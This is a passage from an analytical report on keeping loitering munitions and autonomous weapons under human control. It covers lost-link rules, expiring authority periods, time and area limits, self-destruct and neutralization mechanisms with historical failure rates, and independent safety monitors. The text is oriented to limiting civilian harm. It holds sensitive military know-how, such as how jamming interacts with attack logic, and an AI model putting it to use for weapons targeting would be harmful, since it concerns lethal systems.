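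This is a good argument against using one cautious procedure for every situation, but a much weaker one against a procedure that varies with the target and the phase of the attack, like the one in this example.

| When the link drops | Fixed military target, such as a bunker | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No person has chosen a target | Hold, then return or fly to a crash point | Hold, then return or fly to a crash point |
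| A person has chosen it, and impact is minutes away | Continue, if the seeker can confirm the target | Hold and try to regain contact |
| A person has chosen it, and impact is seconds away | Continue | Continue only if the software has tracked the same vehicle without a break |

Under this scheme, a jammer can't stop an attack on the bunker once a person has chosen it as the target. It can delay an attack on a vehicle, but the crew may recover the munition and try again. A jammer also reveals its position whenever it transmits.

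The scheme has drawbacks. Civilians can arrive at a bunker after the link drops, when no one can call off the attack. More branches also mean more software to test, and the Fire Scout failed to follow even a single instruction to return home. Under constant jamming, the munition would seldom attack vehicles. A commander who can't accept that should ask for a weapon approved to choose its own targets, rather than set an operator-controlled munition to keep looking for targets when its link drops.

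## Setting limits of time and area

A weapon approved to choose its own targets can go on attacking after its link drops. If no order can reach it, only a limit loaded before launch will end its attacks. The commander sets this limit without knowing when it will be needed. The limit can apply to time, area, the type of target or the number of attacks.

### A permission that runs out

An authority period requires a munition to stop attacking unless its permission is renewed, whereas a wave-off or recall stops it only if a message arrives. The ground station sends the munition a permission that is valid for, say, ten minutes, and each new valid permission restarts the clock. If the clock reaches zero, the munition must stop attacking and follow its lost-link procedure. If jamming blocks an order to stop, the munition can therefore continue attacking only for the time left on the clock.

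The idea comes from computing, where such timed permissions appear to have started with a 1989 paper, according to an engineer's review, emptysqua.re's *Leases*. In that paper, also titled *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) studied networks in which workstations keep local copies of files from a shared server. When a file changes, the copies go out of date, and the server can't warn a workstation that has lost its connection. Under a ten-second lease, for example, the server doesn't change the file during that time without the workstation's approval. Afterwards, the workstation has to check with the server before using its copy. If the server can't reach the workstation, it waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

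One rival system, the later version of the Andrew file system, in effect used leases that never expired. Its server notified workstations of changes, and if a notice got lost, a workstation could keep using old data. A check every ten minutes limited how long this could last. A munition that attacks until it receives a stop order could likewise keep attacking if the order got lost, and it has no such check to limit how long.

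Gray and Cheriton valued the ability to "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication". The same ability lets a commander conclude, ten minutes after the last renewal, that every munition with a working timer has stopped attacking, even if none has reported back.

Unlike a file server, which can postpone a change until the lease expires, the crew cannot postpone a ceasefire that starts at a fixed hour. If the ceasefire starts at noon and the authority period is 30 minutes, the crew must send its last renewal by 11:30. The crew cannot plan this way for an ambulance that drives up to the target without notice.

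The commander's conclusion also depends on accurate clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that a slow clock at the leaseholder is dangerous, because the holder keeps using an expired lease, while a fast one only causes extra traffic. Ordinary drift hardly matters over such short periods. A quartz clock running 50 parts per million slow loses less than a tenth of a second in 30 minutes.

Delayed messages matter more. If a relay holds up a permission for four minutes and the munition starts its clock on receipt, the munition can attack for four minutes too long. To prevent this, the munition can send a numbered request for permission and start its clock then. The ground station can't grant the permission until after the request is sent, so the period can't run past its intended end.

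### Timeouts and fuel

The munition in the earlier example has a 40-minute search and loses its link after 10 minutes. Suppose its battery would last for 60 minutes and a stand-down order goes out at minute 15.

| What ends the attacks | Latest possible attack | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| The battery alone | Minute 60 | 45 minutes |
| A fixed timeout of 40 minutes | Minute 40 | 25 minutes |
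| A 10-minute authority period, last renewed at minute 10 | Minute 20 | 5 minutes |

Fuel or battery life is a poor time limit because manufacturers compete to extend it. A better battery makes the munition more useful, but it also lets the munition act on an outdated order for longer. Wind, cold and the battery's age also affect how long the munition can operate, so the commander can't be sure when the danger will end.

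A fixed timeout is the simplest limit. It needs no receiver, which suits a submerged weapon, and an enemy can't extend it with forged messages. If a timeout can be renewed remotely, forged renewals could keep a munition attacking, so its receiver has to authenticate renewals as carefully as stop orders.

The authority period stops the munition earliest, but it is also the most disruptive limit in ordinary use. If nobody had ordered a stand-down in the example, jamming would have deprived the munition of 20 minutes of useful searching. A cautious design combines the two limits, so that renewals let the munition keep attacking only until the fixed timeout.

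An authority period also partly answers an objection raised in the UN talks. States were discussing whether people should be able to give effect to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. According to a UN transcript, one delegation said this seemed to imply constant human control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in practice. With an authority period, a person who changes their mind can stop renewing the weapon's authority, and that decision takes effect within a known time even if the link is down. Engineers can build this, although it is much weaker than constant control.

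### How long should the period be?

A shorter period means fewer attacks after an order that didn't arrive, but also more interruptions when nobody wanted the weapon to stop. Suppose a force has 40 single-use munitions in the air, and each finds a target at an average rate of 0.5 an hour. The link to all of them fails just after a renewal, at the moment when command orders a stand-down. If the link stays down for the whole authority period, the expected number of attacks after the order is

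attacks = munitions × (1 − e^(−rate × period))

A 30-minute period gives 40 × (1 − e^(−0.25)), or about 8.8 attacks, and a 5-minute period gives about 1.6. If fuel were the only limit and the munitions had two hours left, there would be about 25 attacks.

The drawback of a short authority period depends on how long outages last. Suppose outage lengths average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, so an outage is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. The share of outages that outlast the authority period is then e^(−period/10), with the period in minutes.

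| | 5-minute period | 30-minute period |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attacks after the order, if the link stays down throughout the period | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Expected attacks after the order, averaged over outages of all lengths | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Share of outages that outlast the period | 61% | 5% |
| Average searching time lost per outage | 6 minutes | 30 seconds |

The averages in the second row are lower because many outages end early, which lets the stand-down order through. Without any limit the average would be 3.1, so a 30-minute limit makes little difference in a typical outage. It helps mainly in the rare long outage, where it stops the fleet from attacking for hours.

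Even with the 5-minute period, the chance of at least one attack after the order is about 81 percent if the link stays down throughout. Reducing the expected number of such attacks to 0.1 would require a period of about 18 seconds, and almost every outage would then interrupt the mission.

Choosing between the two periods requires a judgment about how much worse an unwanted attack is than missing a wanted one. On average, the shorter period prevents about 1.7 attacks per outage, which are unwanted if the outage coincides with a stand-down and wanted otherwise. If one outage in 100 coincides with a stand-down, the shorter period is better only if an unwanted attack is at least 99 times as bad as missing a wanted one. The actual threshold is lower, because munitions that regain contact can still make some of the missed attacks. It also falls sharply when a ceasefire is near, so there is good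 reason to shorten the period in the final hours before one.

### When the assumptions fail

The assumption about outages matters most. Passing behind a hill may cut the link for seconds, while a jammer parked beside a town may run all day. Suppose that 90 percent of outages average 2 minutes and the other 10 percent average 82. The overall average is still 10 minutes, but now only 17 percent outlast a 5-minute period and 7 percent outlast a 30-minute one. The shorter period now loses far fewer missions, and the longer one saves few more. To choose a good period, a force therefore needs records of how long each outage lasted, not just the average.

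The number of attacks depends on how often munitions find targets. If each found two targets an hour, as it might near a convoy, the 5-minute period would allow about 6 attacks and the 30-minute period about 25. The formula also treats the munitions as independent. If several attack the same truck, they hit fewer targets than the calculated number of attacks.

If the ground station renews permission every few seconds, almost the whole period is left whenever the link fails, so it is only slightly pessimistic to assume that the link fails just after a renewal. If the station renewed only when the old permission was about to run out, half the period would be left on average, but a single lost message could stop the mission.

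If the ground station's software renews the authority period automatically, a renewal shows only that the link works, not that anyone still wants the attack. If a person has to renew each of the 40 munitions separately every 5 minutes, that person makes a decision every 7.5 seconds and will soon approve renewals without checking them. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns in a study with the ICRC that people can end up approving without scrutiny whatever the machine has calculated.

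The study also cites a staffing formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which a team needs one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. For 40 munitions with one warhead each, that comes to 81 people. No army is likely to staff a swarm of cheap munitions this way. It is more realistic to monitor the link with automatic check-ins and require a separate permission that only a person can renew, for one small group of munitions at a time.

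### Keeping a weapon inside an area

A crew sets an area limit by loading the boundary as a list of coordinates. During the flight, software repeatedly compares the munition's estimated position with the boundary and turns the munition back while it still has room to turn. The software also has to check the position of any target. A munition that dives at 15 degrees from an altitude of 300 metres covers about 1,100 metres of ground before impact, so it could start its dive well inside the boundary and still hit something outside.

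If the munition crosses the boundary anyway, a fail-safe should activate. SIPRI describes functions that stop the weapon, destroy it or send it to a specific area if it malfunctions or exceeds its limits of time or space. Users can adjust these functions before launch. Designers can also program no-strike areas, such as hospitals and schools, within the boundary.

An area limit works only if the munition can determine its position. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, the munition can estimate its position from its last fix, its airspeed, its heading and the wind. An undetected wind change of 2 metres per second adds 120 metres of position error every minute.

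Motion sensors help, but they have errors of their own. A constant error of one-thousandth of gravity in the measured acceleration makes the estimated position wrong by about 18 metres after one minute and 440 metres after five, because the position error grows with the square of the time. The more accurate inertial units in airliners drift by roughly one nautical mile (1.9 kilometres) an hour. Cheap munitions carry smaller, less accurate sensors than airliners do.

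The software has to keep the munition far enough inside the boundary to allow for the largest likely error. For example, in a circular search area five kilometres across, the margin might be 200 metres for turning and for the error in the last position fix, plus 120 metres for every minute since that fix.

| Time since the last satellite fix | Margin needed | Share of the area still usable |
|---|---|---|
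| 0 minutes | 200 metres | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 800 metres | 46% |
| 10 minutes | 1,400 metres | 19% |
| 15 minutes | 2,000 metres | 4% |
| About 19 minutes | 2,500 metres | None |

After 19 minutes, the munition's position error could put it outside the area, even if its computer calculates that it is at the exact centre. The area limit therefore acts as a stricter time limit than the 30-minute authority period. With airliner-quality sensors, the same area would remain partly usable for more than an hour. To know which case applies, the designer needs a drift rate measured on the particular munition, in flight and in changing wind.

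No-strike areas, by contrast, have to grow as the position error grows. After ten minutes, the same margin around a hospital near the centre would rule out nearly a third of the original search area. If the software didn't enlarge the no-strike area, the munition might attack the hospital while its computer showed the target a kilometre away.

A camera that matches the ground below to a stored map can stop the position error from growing, although it works poorly over water or fresh snow. A spoofed munition still receives a position, so its software has to start widening the margin when that position fails the cross-check against the other sensors.

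### Limits on targets and on the number of attacks

A limit on target types can make a longer time limit acceptable. Targets that are military by nature, the only kind the ICRC would allow, rarely lose that status during a flight, and software can more easily tell them apart from civilian objects. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that a weapon sent to attack utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike trucks of the same shape driven by fleeing civilians.

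This kind of limit is better at protecting civilians than at enforcing a stand-down. After a ceasefire begins, the software will still match a tank to the stored description. Only a time limit or a message can make the munition abort an attack that its commander no longer wants.

Limiting the number of attacks also limits the damage from a blocked order. A fleet of 40 single-use munitions can make up to 40 attacks, and the munitions can't keep a shared count once the link fails, so the commander has to divide up the permissions beforehand. If only ten of the 40 have permission to attack at any moment, the expected number of attacks in a 30-minute outage falls from 8.8 to 2.2. To get the same result from a time limit alone, the commander would have to cut the period for all 40 to about 7 minutes, and many more outages would interrupt the mission. However, restricting permission to ten munitions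 also slows the fleet's attacks while the link is up, because the other 30 can't attack until they receive permission.

The ICRC finds a precedent for limiting numbers in the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. A weapon that releases explosive submunitions is exempt from the ban only if it contains fewer than ten and each is designed to detect and attack a single object, among other conditions. This shows that states can agree on a number, but the limit applies to the submunitions in one container and does not restrict how many separate loitering munitions a commander may launch at once.

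### Who should set the values

In SIPRI's account, designers limit the types of target, build in fail-safes and make it possible to restrict time and area. Mission planners then set the time and area limits for each mission. SIPRI insists that earlier decisions can't replace control at the point of use, because an engineer can't know which roads refugees will be using two years later.

In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and the commander must judge at that moment whether every possible strike would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The commander must also account for changes that he or she could reasonably foresee. SIPRI also says the attack begins at activation, but some lawyers think it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target.

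If the ICRC is right, doubling the time limit more than doubles the difficulty of the judgment, because the commander knows least about the later minutes. An authority period eases the problem while the link works, since whoever renews it can repeat the judgment with newer information each time. If they renew without checking anything new, the weapon keeps operating on the earlier judgment.

The facts behind the judgment become outdated at very different rates. The examples below draw on the ICRC and SIPRI, and the times are rough estimates.

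| Fact the commander relies on | What can change it | How long it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a warship, tank or military radar | Very little | Usually the whole flight |
| Enemy troops are using a house | The troops leave | Hours or days |
| A civilian vehicle is carrying soldiers | The soldiers get out | One journey |
| No civilians are near the target | Someone walks or drives up | Minutes |
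| A soldier is still fighting | The soldier is wounded or surrenders | Seconds |

A sensible time limit expires before any relevant fact that the weapon can't check for itself is likely to change. The limit may be hours for a radar at sea and a few minutes for a truck on a public road. For a person it is seconds, which is too short for any preset limit to help. This is one reason the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

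Experts disagree about whether better technology could relax these limits. SIPRI describes one group who think more sophisticated weapons will need less control by their users, and another who think the law requires human judgment in context however good the software becomes. Even if the first group is right, weapons would still need time limits. Better software might justify longer limits if it could detect, for example, that a family has walked up to a truck, but without communications it couldn't detect that a commander 50 kilometres away has withdrawn the order.

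The ICRC says that technical features such as self-deactivation don't in themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. The law may require a commander to use another weapon that a person can stop, if doing so is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians. A commander who expects heavy jamming therefore can't just set a time limit and treat the loss of control as unavoidable.

The designer could use the measured drift rate and test results to set maximum limits of time and area that nobody can exceed in the field. The commander would choose lower limits for each mission, which the operator could reduce but not increase during the flight. After the mission, the crew could use its records of outages and position errors to judge whether the limits had been realistic.

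## Making an unused weapon harmless

A munition that stops attacking when it reaches its time limit may still carry a live warhead. If it can't fly home, a built-in mechanism has to make it harmless wherever it comes down. There is little public data on how often these mechanisms work in loitering munitions. But armies have used mines and submunitions (small bombs that a shell or larger bomb releases over its target) with such mechanisms for decades, and clearance teams have counted the ones that failed.

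### Three mechanisms

*Amended Protocol II* (1996), which contains the CCW's rules on mines, defines the three mechanisms that later appeared in the draft clause on autonomous weapons. Self-destruction destroys the munition, while self-neutralization and self-deactivation leave it intact but inoperable.

| Mechanism | What starts it | What can go wrong | Can anyone reverse it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
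| Self-destruction | A timer, a low battery, a missed target or, in some designs, an order | The warhead never armed, the detonator fails or the timer loses power | No | Fragments, if the whole charge explodes |
| Self-neutralization | The same triggers | A part jams, or damage undoes the safe state | In some designs | The munition, with its explosive |
| Self-deactivation | A part running out | The part lasts longer than expected, or another power source takes over | Not if the exhaustion is truly irreversible | The munition, with its explosive |

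Only self-destruction removes the explosive, but it needs a working detonator, so a fault that keeps the warhead from exploding on its target can also keep it from destroying itself.

Self-neutralization may involve draining the firing circuit or moving the detonator out of line with the main charge. The protocol doesn't require the change to be permanent. A reversible design lets the crew recover the munition and use it again, but an enemy who finds it may be able to do the same.

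Self-deactivation is a good back-up because it needs no trigger, but it is slow and nobody can predict exactly when it will take effect. A flat rechargeable battery fits the definition poorly because someone could recharge it.

### Drifting mines and spent torpedoes

According to the text published by the U.S. State Department, the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines bans unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless when they miss their target.

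The rule for drifting mines resembles a one-hour authority period because the countdown starts when control ends. The convention doesn't specify how a mine must become harmless, so it could comply by sinking, flooding its firing circuit or exploding.

The rules were weak in practice. Countries without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks as soon as possible, and the convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it. The legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also excludes modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without touching it. The study still concludes that the convention has shaped customary law on sea mines.

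The convention doesn't cover naval drones either. A similar one-hour limit would have required the drone that exploded in the port of Constanța to become harmless long before it got there.

### Ten thousand mines under the 1996 standard

*Amended Protocol II* limits how long anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance by artillery or aircraft may remain active. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

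Suppose a force scatters 10,000 such mines and all activate. After 30 days, up to 1,000 may remain because self-destruction failed. After 120 days, no more than 10 may still work. If 1,000 did remain, the back-up would have to disable at least 990 of them, or 99 percent.

Those 990 mines still contain explosive. A clearance team can't tell by looking which 10 still work, so it has to treat all 1,000 as live. The standard lowers the risk to someone who steps on a mine much more than it reduces the work of clearing them.

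The standard also leaves out mines that never activate. If 5 percent of the 10,000 failed to activate, the permitted 10 percent would apply to the other 9,500, and up to 1,450 mines could remain on the ground. The limits apply to how manufacturers design and construct the mines, so exceeding them in the field wouldn't by itself prove a violation. The protocol separately requires the parties to clear, remove, destroy or maintain their minefields without delay once the fighting ends.

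The rule for scattered anti-vehicle mines is looser. It requires self-destruction or self-neutralization, with self-deactivation as a back-up, only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no numerical limit.

These rules do not cover a loitering munition in flight, because the protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes near or touches it. The ICRC says a munition delivered by drone counts as a remotely delivered mine if it meets that definition, but it treats a loitering munition as a munition in its own right. A drone that waits beside a road and explodes by itself when a truck passes would probably fall under the looser anti-vehicle rule, if it counts as a mine.

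### The mines of the 1991 Gulf War

US forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002). Nearly all were Gators, a mix of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines that aircraft drop in cluster bombs. Crews set the mines to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If a mine failed to self-destruct, its battery was supposed to run down within 120 days.

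The Pentagon said the self-destruct mechanism was 99.99 percent reliable, which would have left about 12 unexploded mines. A contractor, Conventional Munitions Systems, reported finding 1,977 while clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors.

The Department of Defense objected that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. The contractor had reported 746 RAAM artillery-fired anti-tank mines, although US forces had fired only 432. GAO replied that the department had supplied no better figures and had used the contractor's data in one of its own studies. The Pentagon's mine program manager had also visited the clearance operation and judged its record-keeping thorough and accurate.

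The discrepancy in the RAAM figure is serious, but it can't explain the whole gap. Excluding both types of artillery-fired mine from the count still leaves 1,046 Gators, about 90 times as many as a 99.99 percent success rate would have left in all of Kuwait and Iraq.

The contractor's count may include mines that never armed, which the Pentagon's reliability figure may leave out. In Gator tests, 99 percent of the mines survived landing. Of the survivors, 97 percent of the anti-tank mines and 95 percent of the anti-personnel mines armed. At those rates, about 4,000 of the Gators used in the war would have survived landing but failed to arm. If their timers never started, the contractor could have found more than 1,000 Gators even if nearly every armed one had destroyed itself.

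The Army's field manual gave a higher failure rate than the Pentagon did, warning in 1998 that 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. That would be roughly 2,400 to 5,900 of the mines used in the Gulf. The contractor's 1,977 mines are 1.7 percent of all those used there, but nobody has published comparable counts for the other six sectors or for Iraq.

The evidence about how dangerous the leftover mines were is weaker. The contractor's staff told GAO that mines they believed were Gators had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, possibly because of the heat. The military attributed none of its 81 mine casualties to American mines, although the mine type was unknown in 46 of them.

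### The M85 in Lebanon

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 submunition because older American submunitions often failed to explode. One 155-millimetre artillery shell releases 49 M85s, each weighing 292 grams and containing 44 grams of explosive.

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes how the M85 submunition is designed to destroy itself if it doesn't explode on impact. The shell's spin moves a slide inside the submunition as it falls, which brings the detonator into position and lights a slow-burning fuse. The fuse should set off the detonator 15 seconds later, usually 5 to 7 seconds after landing.

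This back-up has two weaknesses. It can't work if the slide jams before the submunition is fully armed, and it uses the same detonator as the impact fuze. In Lebanon, about half of the unexploded M85s from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, so both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism had failed to set them off. Most of the others had never armed, so their self-destruct mechanisms couldn't work.

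Ynetnews reports that IMI claimed less than 1 percent of M85s failed to explode. Norwegian tests in 2006 found a failure rate of 1.11 percent. After the war in Lebanon that year, researchers estimated much higher rates at three sites.

| Site | Submunitions released | Unexploded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

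Together, these make 42 failures among at most 392 submunitions, or about 11 percent. That is strong evidence that the rate in these places was far above 1 percent, but weaker evidence for a single rate across Lebanon. Israel hadn't released its firing data, so the researchers worked out the number of shells from empty casings and other parts on the ground. Clearance teams also had no reason to report sites where every M85 had exploded, which could push the estimate up. At another site, a clearance group estimated a failure rate of 1.5 to 3 percent, although it expected a fuller search to find more failures.

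King and colleagues made the estimate more cautious by leaving out shells that opened too low or not at all. With those shells included, the failure rate at CBU 601 Alpha would have been 25 percent.

The M85 still did better than older types. In *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, Norwegian People's Aid estimates a failure rate of at least 20 percent for the American M42 and M46, which have no self-destruct mechanism. King and colleagues caution that the M85's better construction, age or storage could explain some of the difference. In the Norwegian tests, only 35 submunitions needed their self-destruct mechanisms, and 26 of those mechanisms worked. Most of the other submunitions exploded on impact.

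There was also a dispute over which failures to count. IMI gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which counted only armed duds. Norwegian researchers then put 93 unarmed M85s in cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. They expected none to explode, but 18 did. A munition that was safe when it landed can become dangerous when someone moves it, so a self-neutralized warhead needs to withstand rough handling too.

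In Europe, where Lithuania has left the treaty banning cluster munitions, some supporters of these weapons are again arguing that newer self-destruct mechanisms have reduced the danger. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) rejects this and says that no new design changes the conclusions of the M85 study. The group helped produce that study and campaigns against cluster munitions, and its notice gives no new field counts.

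### What carries over to loitering munitions

The M85's failure rate doesn't directly apply to loitering munitions. Many M85s failed because the shell's spin or their violent release damaged them, but a loitering munition flies much more gently. It can also monitor its battery, position and fuze, and destroy or neutralize itself while its electronics still work.

That advantage disappears if the munition is shot down or crashes without warning. The impact may tear the battery away from an electronic timer, leaving the warhead unable to destroy itself, or the battery may stay connected to a damaged firing circuit. Either way, a clearance team would have trouble telling what state the munition was in.

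The M85's dependence on arming also matters for any munition that arms late. An operator arms a Switchblade 300 only after choosing a target, so one that never finds a target may end its flight unarmed. It would then have to arm before it could destroy itself. A designer who doesn't want it to arm without an attack order may prefer neutralization, even though that leaves the explosive in place.

Loitering munitions usually leave fewer unexploded warheads than cluster weapons because each carries one warhead. Norwegian People's Aid gives the example of 500 missiles with a 10 percent failure rate. If each missile carries a single warhead, 50 warheads are left unexploded, but if each releases 950 submunitions, 47,500 submunitions are left unexploded.

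However, an army that launches large numbers of cheap munitions can still leave many unexploded. If it launched 10,000, a fifth of them never attacked and 10 percent of those failed to destroy themselves, 200 would remain. Many of them would carry far more explosive than an M85.

### Choosing a mechanism for the place

Over a town, self-neutralization is usually safer than self-destruction, because even the M85's small charge can throw lethal fragments 10 to 12 metres. But the neutralized munition may fall through a roof or end up in rubble that workers later clear. If the munition can still reach an empty crash point, the best choice is for it to fly there before using either mechanism.

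Over open water with no ships nearby, self-destruction is the better choice because it leaves no intact warhead to drift ashore or catch in a fishing net. Near a harbour or an oil terminal, an explosion could do more damage than a neutralized munition that a team can reach.

Near friendly troops, a predictable self-destruct time matters as much as reliability. According to the Army's manual, scatterable mines self-destruct after 80 to 100 percent of the set time, so a mine set for 15 days may explode on day 12. In the Gulf War, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator mine missions without reporting or recording them, and US ground units later found themselves moving through the minefields. Timothy Connolly, a former Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many officers said they would never use scatterable mines in their own area, even self-destructing ones.

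A loitering munition's electronic clock can be much more precise, but nearby troops still need to know when and where the munition will explode. If they might reach it before then, neutralization is safer.

The case for self-destruction is strongest where the enemy might recover the munition, because they would get a neutralized munition's explosive, its seeker and perhaps the codes that authenticate stop orders. If an explosion would endanger civilians, the munition could instead erase its codes and neutralize itself, though the enemy would still get the hardware.

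*Amended Protocol II* bans fitting a self-deactivating mine with a device that explodes when someone moves the mine, if the device can still work after the mine has stopped working. Some designers might want to protect a recovered loitering munition with such a device, but the same rule would make sense for these weapons because the people most likely to move one after a war are farmers, children and clearance workers.

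### When someone finds one

The OSMP (2025), an online archive of munitions photographs, warns visitors not to approach munitions under any circumstances. One entry shows a small commercial drone fitted with a homemade bomb. An analyst judged it "probably still functional" despite its crude construction.

Improvised drones are harder to identify than factory-made weapons. The *Explosive Ordnance Guide for Ukraine*, from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, lists details such as a munition's size, explosive and fuze. Its entries are less useful if a local workshop has changed the warhead or wiring.

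Clearance organisations are still adapting to explosives delivered by drones. The UN's 2026 meeting of mine action directors included a side event on whether these organisations were "behind the curve", according to the *NDM-UN29 Summary Report* (2026) from UNMAS, the UN's mine action service. In April, UNMAS (2026) published a technical paper on armed drones in Colombia. In UN News' *Civilian dangers multiply as drones transform Ukraine's battlefield* (2026), UNMAS senior adviser Paul Heslop described a wider and deeper battlefield in Ukraine. The article warns that drones are creating dangers for farming and recovery that will outlast the fighting.

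UNDP's *Debris and Explosive Ordnance* (2026) treats large-scale rubble removal in cities as mainly an engineering job, with bomb disposal teams giving targeted support instead of clearing everything first. It stresses that this approach can't remove all the risk. Records of where munitions were lost would help those teams decide where to look.

The US military is giving its bomb disposal technicians more training on one-way attack drones, Task & Purpose reports. The technicians' existing rule for Gator mines is to wait 22 days and then normally blow them up in place from a distance. The wait is the longest timer setting, 15 days, plus a 50 percent safety margin.

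A team that finds a loitering munition can't work out how long to stay away unless it knows the longest timer setting and whether a crash could have stopped the timer. *Amended Protocol II* requires armed forces to record where they scattered mines, how many they used and when the mines should self-destruct. Armies could keep the same records for every loitering munition that doesn't return, along with its last known position and what its mechanism should have done. They could give these records to clearance teams when the fighting ends.

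## Keeping the stop function independent and proving that it works

In 2010 a Fire Scout helicopter flew towards Washington because its software failed to carry out the instruction to return. A weapon's timeout or area limit can fail in the same way if it is part of the mission software, the code that navigates, searches and attacks. If that code freezes or miscalculates, the fault can affect both the attack and the means of stopping it. It is safer to put the stop function in separate, simpler equipment that engineers can check more thoroughly.

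Suppose a munition has a radio abort and a timeout, and each fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. If one failure in ten comes from a shared cause that disables both, such as a faulty common battery or processor, they fail together about once in 900 uses.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its two usual parts, a monitor that watches the vehicle's state and the main controller's commands, and a backup controller that takes over when those commands would break a safety rule. Otherwise the commands pass through unchanged. The monitor works the same way whether the main controller is a pilot, a conventional autopilot or a neural network, so a more complicated controller doesn't make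 the monitor harder to check.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed but can no longer stop in time. The munition in the earlier dive example needs 3 seconds to pull away at 80 metres per second, so it can no longer do so once it is within 240 metres of its target. A monitor that reacts in a tenth of a second can wait until 248 metres, whereas the operator had to see a problem at 400. But the monitor can act only on what it measures, such as an expired permission or a crossed boundary, so it won't detect a child running into view.

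The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is a working example. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed the unconscious pilot three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

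Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Both counts seem to be several years old, so the total may be higher now. The US Navy is due to begin installing the system on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

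These saves are strong evidence that a monitor can take over a fast aircraft at the right moment. They don't give a success rate, because neither organization reports how often the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily. Avoiding the ground is simpler than supervising an attack, because a munition is supposed to hit something and its monitor has to distinguish permitted impacts from forbidden ones.

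Hobbs and colleagues add that some confidence in the main controller is still needed even with a monitor. If the mission software attempts a forbidden attack on one flight in 1,000 and the monitor misses one attempt in 100, a forbidden attack happens once in 100,000 flights. If the software attempts one on every tenth flight, the same monitor lets one through every 1,000 flights.

### A monitor for a weapon

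In a loitering munition, the monitor could be a small separate computer with its own clock and its own receiver for stop orders. It would control an interlock that keeps the warhead from arming. The mission software could request an attack, but the warhead would arm only while the monitor gave permission. The monitor would withdraw permission when the authority period ended, when a genuine stop order arrived, or when it could no longer confirm that the munition was inside its area. Permission would also end if the monitor lost power.

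A munition is still in the air after its warhead is disarmed, so the monitor also needs a backup flight plan. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar approach for cars, in which a monitor checks whether a command would leave the car able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. For a munition, the budget would be battery life, and the monitor would end the search while the munition could still reach an empty crash point.

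The monitor needs its own clock because a frozen mission computer could otherwise freeze the time limit too. The monitor can also compare its clock with the mission computer's and end the authority period if they differ by more than a set amount.

A separate receiver keeps one radio fault from blocking every stop order. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which covers the equipment that ends a US test flight when a missile or drone goes astray, requires one for remotely piloted vehicles that carry an autopilot. This independent receiver is the main way to end the flight. The ordinary control link is the backup and can't override the independent receiver. A second receiver and battery add weight that a 1.7-kilogram munition can hardly carry, though the standard allows both receivers to share a passive part such as an antenna.

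Navigation is harder to separate. Auto GCAS works independently of the pilot, but AFRL notes that it relies on GPS and a terrain database. If a weapon's monitor took its position from the same satellite receiver as the mission software, spoofing could give both a false position. The Range Commanders Council requires at least two independent tracking sources for systems that end a flight autonomously, and it limits tracking gaps to three seconds. A cheap munition that depends on satellite navigation could not meet that limit under jamming.

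An F-16 pilot can override Auto GCAS, but a weapon's mission software should not be able to override its monitor. An operator who wants the attack to continue can send a new permission, which the monitor authenticates like any other order.

### The Navy's drone-boat accidents

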